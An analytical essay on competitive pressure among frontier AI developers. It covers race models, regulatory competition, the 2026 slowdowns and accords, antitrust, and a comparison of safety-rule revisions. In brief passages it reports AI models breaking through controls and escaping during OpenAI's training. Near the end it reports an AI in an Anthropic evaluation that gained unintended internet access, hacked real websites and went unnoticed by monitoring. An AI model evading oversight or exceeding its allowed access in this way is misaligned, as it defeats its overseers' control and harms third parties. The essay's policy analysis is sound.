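*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one developer's restraint would reduce the risk. Its model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

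| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One of three slows to the pace of the common rule | 35% at each of its rivals | Differs by developer | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

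Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the rewards for speed so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The model shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it cannot establish whether competition is actually that strong.

One company acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule for all three would bring, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also tried a starting risk of 25%, which a common rule would cut to about 4%. In that version, rivalry over who leads the market explains on average 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main version. The rest of the gap comes from each developer ignoring most of the danger its speed creates for the others.

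In Gan's model, developers would also slow to the common pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because none of them could then get ahead. In practice, they would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they did publish.

### An experiment with human players

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

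The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They then looked for other patterns among 338 players. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The second result is weaker because it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices.

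Both patterns suggest that rivals' behaviour affects people more than the size of the risk does. But the researchers found them only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test the patterns. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people who had no part in the race.

### Competition between states and countries

Governments face a similar temptation if loose rules attract companies from places with strict ones. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviews research on labour, environmental, corporate and financial rules. For a race to happen, companies have to move because of differences in regulation, and governments have to write their rules with those moves in mind. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that both conditions rarely hold. More often, politics within each state or country leads to a mixture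 of strict and loose rules. Where rules do become more alike, governments have usually agreed on common ones or copied each other.

California loosened its rules for savings and loan associations in the 1980s, one of the rare cases of competition lowering standards. Companies have less reason to move to escape AI laws, because the EU's and Colorado's laws apply wherever the developer is based. A company could avoid them only by giving up those markets.

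This can make strict rules spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers did not want to lose the state's large market, and once they had built cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. In a modest AI example, OpenAI uses a single *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU. The effect may be weaker for AI than for cars, since a developer can switch off a feature in one region without redesigning its product.

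Strict and loose rules can also converge. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that US states often settle on moderate, familiar rules because companies ask for rules they already know, similar rules work better together, and a state with mainstream rules runs less risk of federal intervention. This fits Colorado better than a race to the bottom does, since the state feared both isolation and federal penalties. Microsoft similarly matched its framework reviews to the European code's minimum.

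Governments respond to each other's rules even though races are rare. The Bank of England and the EU both delayed bank rules because of American plans, without waiting for any bank to move. Existing minimum standards may prevent races that would otherwise happen. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued that competition between US states would cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards. AI safety has no comparable federal minimums, so the record in other fields may make competition over AI rules look less dangerous than it is.

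### When stricter rules help large companies

A company can also profit from stricter rules if complying takes a larger share of its rivals' revenue. Suppose a testing requirement costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. If the start-up left the market as a result, the large company might earn more from the start-up's former customers than it had spent on testing.

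Critics often accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations of this kind when Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI. The Blaze's opinion article *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported a similar complaint about Amodei's November proposals from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who objected that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out.

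The proposals would not affect the start-up in the example. They cover companies whose models are at or near the frontier, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for fewer hurdles for smaller companies. But developers of cheap open models threaten Anthropic's prices more than small start-ups do, and some of them are close enough to the frontier for the rules to apply. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company as denying that it ever advocated a ban on open models. Even so, action against distillation would make it more expensive to catch up with Anthropic.

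Most of the lobbying in the earlier cases sought to delay or weaken strict rules. Trade associations representing large American technology companies supported the EU's delay, and technology companies fought the liability provision in Colorado. If strict rules mainly protected large companies, more of them would likely have defended these laws. A company may still support rules that suit its own position and oppose others, so the details of a proposal matter more than who makes it. Flat fees and heavy paperwork favour big companies, while a rule that applies only to the most capable models mainly burdens the leading developers.

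### The slowdowns of 2026

Competitor clauses are good evidence that developers see a collective action problem, but OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay show that developers do not always respond by cutting safeguards. Each company accepted a setback that its rivals did not share, which cannot be explained if cutting safeguards is always in a developer's interest.

OpenAI's case resembles the one in which the expected loss rises from 10 to 16, because the breaches by its models gave it a strong reason of its own to act. Anthropic reported no such trigger for its delay, so this explanation fits its case less well. The time lost by waiting was not trivial either. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

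*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers another explanation, a "Race to the Top" in which good practice helps a company attract staff and customers. When recruits join because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, but one example fits it. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators inside the company access similar to its employees', and OpenAI soon promised the same.

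Customers can create similar pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on a developer's AI and bear some of the cost when it goes wrong. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition between them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This works for mistakes that cost the businesses money, but it does little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the victims don't choose which model to buy.

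In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Amodei's tactic with recruits but doubted the strategy as a whole. Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety when it is ahead, but staying ahead also pushes them to develop AI faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so copying them would not make up for the extra speed. He also reports that the evaluators were promised employee-like access but have not received everything that implied, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

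Developers have matched each other more readily on oversight than on speed. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for slowing down in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, after both of OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic didn't announce its delay until 30 November, so those releases cannot show how Google will respond to it. If Anthropic's rivals also slow down in early 2027, that would suggest developers are in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where one company's restraint can encourage another's.

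### An accord, a law and shared limits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

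Gan's model suggests why the missing speed limit matters. If all three developers raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. They would offset some of the added safety by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The accord's audits could still be valuable for reasons outside the model, such as finding dangerous mistakes.

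Amodei's proposed legislation would add both penalties and a speed limit. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess risks before they release a new frontier model, and also when they start training it or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- The government or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies. Authorities could stop a release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
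- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and authorities could stop training or deployment until they did.

States could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the law.

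The power to stop a model works like the penalty of 6 in the example, because it removes the advantage of cutting safeguards. The waiting period limits speed directly. Anthropic's trial of it lasts only 14 days and binds no other company. If the law required the wait, a company that waited would know that its closest American rivals had to wait too.

Le Pogam objected that the plan depends on the regulator but includes little about how to keep officials honest. That concern is reasonable, since the federal government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing its criteria. Clear legal procedures, which Amodei also wants, would partly address it. Mowshowitz supports audited risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from complying only on paper. Other critics want much stronger limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers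 Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different approach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants developers to agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. All developers would share this if-then commitment, so no company would have to stop alone. Altman supported the proposal.

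The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely options, so better models have lower scores. Developers can calculate perplexity easily and compare scores if they all use the same text. But it measures danger only indirectly. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is one reason to include other measurements, as Pachocki proposes. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, so nobody can yet tell whether it would slow any developer down.

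A 2023 proposal shows how such limits could become enforceable without a new law. In Marketplace's interview *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that all frontier developers should pause when one of them finds dangerous abilities in a model. Several developers could hire the same auditor and write the duty to pause into their contracts. Schuett saw this as an intermediate step and expected governments would eventually need to enforce the requirement.

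A federal law became somewhat more likely in November. The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections could lead to new efforts to regulate AI, although Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices or worse products. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

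The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public support alone is weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader can favour a slowdown without promising the others anything. A common limit that every company commits not to cross would look much more like an agreement.

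Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

An exemption would give companies more certainty, but they could abuse it. Executives who meet to discuss how fast to train models could easily move on to prices or release dates. In the example with two developers, an agreement to keep safeguards raises each company's earnings from 30 to 45, entirely by avoiding accidents. An agreement on prices would also raise earnings, but at customers' expense. A slowdown is harder to classify than either agreement. Gan points out that a common rule would leave more computing power for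 serving customers now but would delay better models, so its overall effect on customers is unclear.

Current law leaves some room for companies to cooperate. Under Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, officials judge certain research ventures and joint work on standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Safety tests and security requirements fit this approach more easily than a limit on research does. Officials could issue further guidance on which discussions they consider acceptable, but customers could still sue. If a statute set the limits, companies would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because they could comply without making agreements with each other.

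## How revisions made for economic reasons differ from revisions made on new evidence

The table below compares eighteen revisions of AI, banking, car and air-quality rules. The four that clearly followed new evidence all made a rule stricter, while the nine with mainly economic causes all relaxed a rule or blocked a stricter one. This does not prove that we can infer why a rule was revised from whether it was tightened or relaxed, because the sample is small and not random, and most of the cases became well known because people fought over them.

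### Eighteen revisions

Four questions help identify why a standard was revised: Did a new finding prompt the revision? Would it have happened if costs and competition had stayed the same? Could the same review have moved the standard in the opposite direction? Who made the decision? The last column gives a judgement based on all four answers.

| Revision | Direction | Stated reason | New finding | Who decided | End date | Main cause |
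|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, 2025 | Relaxed | Theft by insiders adds little to the biological threat | None | Anthropic | None | Probably economic |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Relaxed | Ambiguous tests, little regulation, duties too hard to meet alone | Inconclusive tests and laboratory trial | Anthropic | None | Mixed |
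| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | Tightened | Time for security and alignment | None named | Anthropic | After at least six weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, 2025 | Relaxed | A rival's unguarded model would limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve | None | OpenAI | None | Economic |
| OpenAI pauses and isolates training, 2026 | Tightened | Models had broken through controls | The breaches | OpenAI | Pauses ended; new controls have no end date | Evidence |
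| EU delays its high-risk AI rules, 2026 | Relaxed | Standards and authorities not ready | Only about readiness and cost | Parliament and Council | December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly economic |
| EU bans "nudification" apps, 2026 | Tightened | Widespread use of such systems | Harm that had already happened | Parliament and Council | None | Evidence |
| Colorado replaces its AI law, 2026 | Relaxed | Cost, and no comparable rules elsewhere | Agencies disagreed about what the law covered | Legislature and governor | None | Mainly economic |
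| Trump revokes AI reporting duties, 2025 | Relaxed | Rules endangered the US lead | None | President | None | Economic |
| Trump asks for early access to models, 2026 | Tightened | Danger of AI-assisted hacking | Thousands of flaws found by Mythos | President | None | Evidence |
| US restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Tightened | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | A way around some safeguards, of disputed importance | Commerce Secretary | None; lifted after 18 days | Unclear |
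| Regulator cuts capital rules for savings and loans, 1980–1982 | Relaxed | Losses would fade as interest rates fell | None | Federal Home Loan Bank Board | None | Economic |
| Congress and the Fed ease rules for mid-sized banks, 2018–2019 | Relaxed | Too costly for banks that seemed safe | None | Congress and the Fed | None | Economic |
| Fed exempts safe assets from a leverage rule, 2020 | Relaxed | Sudden surge in deposits and government bonds | Ratios fell without a matching rise in risk | The Fed | One year | Mixed |
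| Britain and the EU delay parts of Basel III | Relaxed | Uncertain US plans | None about danger | Bank of England; EU | 2027 | Economic |
| NHTSA repeals its car restraint rule, 1981 | Relaxed | Detachable belts would do too little for $1 billion | Carmakers' plans to use such belts | NHTSA | None | Mixed |
| White House stops a stricter ozone limit, 2011 | Tightening blocked | Regulatory burden; another review was coming | None | President | Review due in 2013 | Economic |
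| EPA lowers the ozone limit, 2015 | Tightened | Protection of health | More than 1,000 newer studies | EPA | Review every five years | Evidence |

The terms of a review help show whether a revision was made for economic reasons or because of new evidence. Colorado's 2025 special session could only ease the AI law, while the EPA's regular reviews can tighten or loosen the ozone limit. Knowing who made the revision hardly helps, because Trump, OpenAI and the EU's legislators each made one revision for economic reasons and another because of evidence.

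### Timing, breadth and direction

Revisions made for economic reasons often come just before a requirement starts to cost money. The EU's delay took effect six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before activating it. Colorado changed its law twice before any company had to comply. The revisions made on new evidence came after a discovery or an incident, such as the escape of OpenAI's models or the announcement of Mythos.

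The banking cases do not fit this pattern. Congress eased the rules for mid-sized banks eight years after passing them, and the savings and loan regulator acted when losses were already severe. The pattern is also partly circular, since timing is one of the clues used to judge why a rule was revised. A late change can also have an innocent explanation, because staff often learn what a rule requires only when they have to apply it.

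In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they could never risk writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and thinks developers should sometimes keep to a rule they have come to regard as foolish, even when it puts them at a real disadvantage.

Revisions made for economic reasons also tend to be broader. The EU changed duties on staff training, registration and machinery along with the starting dates, and Colorado removed several classes of duty. The revisions made on new evidence were narrower. EPA changed one number in 2015, and the EU's ban covers one kind of output. But some economic revisions are also narrow. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders was a single footnote, and the White House blocked a single number in 2011. Breadth is a better clue within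 a package, where the official reason may not explain every change. The EU's reason, for example, does not explain its weaker duty to train staff.

The link with direction is the strongest in the table, but some cases outside the table don't fit it. Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models with some ability to copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that only prompts more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while it was still learning about the threat, and no longer believed that abilities at that level required ASL-3. This change relaxed the policy based on a revised view of the danger, although the changelog cites no study that outsiders could check.

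Evidence may favour tightening because danger is easier to demonstrate than safety. One escape proves that a model can get out, but a year without one is only weak evidence that it can't. A tightening can also have an economic motive, such as burdening smaller rivals, but none of the six tightenings in the table clearly had such a motive.

### Openness and ease of reversal

Zhu found that developers disclose weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. When Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped the promise to pause, it did not mention that it had also removed a commitment to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Five weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.1 of its policy and described the changes as mostly clarifications, but Zhu found five material changes, of which four weakened a commitment and one added a new one.

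Secrecy is a poor guide to why a standard was revised. Governments are often much more open about economic motives. The European Commission said it wanted to help European companies compete, and Obama mentioned the economic recovery when he stopped the ozone limit. Revisions made on new evidence can be less open, because the evidence itself may be sensitive. The US government uses a classified test to decide which models it wants to see early. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions to METR's report on AI research in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

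How easily a revision can be undone depends more on who made it than on why. OpenAI could drop its stricter training rules at any time, while restoring Colorado's impact assessments would take a new law. End dates make revisions easier to undo, as the Fed's one-year exemption showed, but they don't always reverse all the effects. Some recruitment tools first sold during the EU's delay will stay exempt after it ends.

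### A threshold redefined because it was hard to test

Anthropic's AI research threshold is one of the hardest cases to classify as an economic or evidence-based revision. The July 2026 revision addressed a real difficulty in measuring progress, but it also raised the baseline. The baseline is now at least the fastest rate of progress Anthropic has sustained over three or more generations of models without significant help from AI.

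A clearer definition of a threshold can also be more lenient. Suppose a developer's models gained an average of 10 points a year on some index of ability between 2018 and 2024, but 14 points a year in their fastest sustained period. If they now gain 22 points a year, they have crossed a threshold set at twice the average rate, but not the new threshold, which is twice the fastest sustained rate, or 28 points a year.

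An internal estimate, made before the revision, of how Anthropic's models scored under both definitions would largely settle the question. If the models were below both thresholds, the new wording did not relieve the company of any duty at the time. If they had crossed only the old threshold, Anthropic removed a duty just as it began to apply.

The public evidence is mixed. Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to a week after the revision. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company found that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. METR later judged that the report had understated the acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence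 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR used a different baseline from either version of the threshold, so its estimate cannot show whether the models had crossed one, but it suggests they may have been close enough in July for the threshold's wording to matter.

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that it had met the new definition. This is some evidence against the suspicion that it rewrote the threshold to avoid crossing it, though by then crossing it no longer generally required a pause.

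A second threshold, for new biological and chemical weapons, raises the same problem. The old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. In *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, quotes Anthropic's view that the change only clarified its intent. Anthropic also said that its earlier arguments for why past models fell short would still hold. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only one route to such a weapon.

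Anthropic's assurance covers past models, but a future model might help a team in some other way and cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic or an outside reviewer could settle the matter by assessing the company's next few models under both wordings and publishing the results. METR (2026) has already reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, and expected the company to change the public text afterwards.

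### A law delayed because its standards were late

Missing standards were a real problem for the EU, and the Commission's original proposal offers a way to measure how much of the delay they explain. It would have given stand-alone systems six months' notice once standards were ready.

| Standards ready | Start under the Commission's proposal | Delay explained by the standards | Remaining delay |
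|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | 2 June 2027 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 2 March 2027 | 2 September 2027 | 13 months | 3 months |
| 2 June 2027 or later | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | None |

If legislators postpone the rules again after the standards are ready, the lack of standards will look more like an excuse. Records of the negotiations between Parliament and the Council could also show whether the two institutions chose fixed dates to give companies time to prepare or mainly to save them money.

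The records could not show whether the rules would have worked without standards. Authorities in several countries could have tested this by assessing the same recruitment tool using only the text of the AI Act. Conflicting results would have supported the delay with evidence about how well the safeguard worked. If the authorities had agreed, the case for waiting would have rested mostly on cost. Neither result would have shown that recruitment tools had become less likely to discriminate.

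### When cost is a good reason to change a standard

The best objection to this comparison is that regulators and companies are supposed to consider cost. Money and staff used for a weak safeguard are not available for a better one, and a government that ignored cost would keep wasteful rules. Justice Rehnquist also thought that a new administration could legitimately weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

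Economic reasons can justify a revision, and new evidence can lead to a mistaken one if it is poor. When the reason is cost, it matters whether the developer has learned something new about that cost. Suppose a developer adopts a test that it expects to cost $1 million per model. If the test turns out to cost $10 million, the developer has good reason to reconsider, because it judged the test worthwhile at a much lower cost. If the test costs $1 million as expected, the developer has already accepted that price. To justify dropping the test, it has to show that the benefit has shrunk or explain why it now cares less about the risk.

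Most of the cases involve both economic reasons and new evidence. Anthropic knew in 2023 that pausing would be expensive, but learned only later that unclear tests could force it to pause without proof of danger. Colorado's governor complained about compliance costs on the day he signed the law, but the extent of state agencies' disagreement about which software it covered became clear only later. Regulators in Britain and the EU learned that American banks might escape the cost of the Basel rules, but found no new cost in the rules themselves.

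New information about cost can also support a stricter rule. The expected cost of a 70 ppb ozone limit, for example, fell sharply before EPA adopted it. Reviewers who consider higher costs should be equally willing to consider lower ones.

When cost is accepted as a reason to revise a safety standard, it becomes more important to know how much risk the developer will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues argue that if a developer states the probability and severity of harm it will accept, outsiders can see when it weakens its standards. All twelve developers they assessed scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Without one, a developer can describe a revision as more efficient when it has decided to accept more risk.

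### Weighing a catastrophe that nobody can estimate

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the size of a harm by how much a rule lowers its probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and could prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion in damage. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. The answer depends almost entirely on a guess about that reduction. If one expert estimates 0.001 points and another estimates 1 point, the safeguard is worth $10 million a year by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second.

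Cyberattacks, like AI risks, change quickly, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) reports that even insurers' more advanced methods for assessing them rely almost entirely on past events and claims. AI catastrophes have no such record. The paper also cites work by Callander and Li suggesting that regulators may find it harder to get private information from developers as more companies enter the field. The companies that want a rule changed may therefore hold most of the evidence about whether the change is safe.

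One alternative is to compare the regret of each choice, which is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. The regrets below use the figures above and assume the safeguard removes the extra risk completely.

| | Small danger | Large danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard | $190 million | None |
| Drop the safeguard | None | $9.8 billion |

Someone who wants to minimize their maximum regret would keep the safeguard without having to decide which expert is right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this method to choose fixed shares of computing power for research and safety before anyone knows how much safety work will achieve. The shares have to perform tolerably in thirteen situations, including some where safety research is less productive than expected or its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models.

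A serious weakness of the method is that its result depends on which situations the analyst includes. Suppose an opponent of the safeguard adds a situation in which the safeguard slows a careful developer, a careless rival takes the lead, and the expected damage rises by $20 billion. Keeping the safeguard then has the larger maximum regret. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally has roughly this form. Comparing regrets cannot show whether such a situation is likely enough to include, so the argument still needs evidence about rivals.

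Delay can make AI less safe as well as cost money. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on research that separates risks that build up with progress from those that build up with time. If each advance in AI brings its own danger, a pause postpones that danger, but if a model already in use has an unfixed flaw, every extra month of use adds risk. The same paper cites a finding by Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when people are still learning about a technology's dangers. That finding supports agreeing in advance on what evidence would raise or lower a limit, rather than making the limit permanent or letting its author change it at will.

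### What a rival's conduct can reveal about risk

A rival's conduct can be evidence only of certain things. For example, the marginal-risk argument depends on the factual claim that a rival's unguarded model gives attackers the same help as the developer's own, and the developer can test that claim.

A period without a catastrophe after a rival's release is much weaker evidence about the danger. If an unguarded model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, 99 years out of 100 would pass without one. A developer that saw a rival go a year without causing one would have almost no reason to lower its estimate of the danger, though it would have a strong commercial reason to want to.

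Rivals can also supply evidence for stricter rules. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one developer commits to a safeguard, others find it harder to argue that the safeguard is impractical. A rival's accidents provide even more direct evidence. Mowshowitz reports that an AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one of Anthropic's evaluations, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic's monitoring had missed this, and the company discovered it only during a large review prompted by OpenAI's failures.
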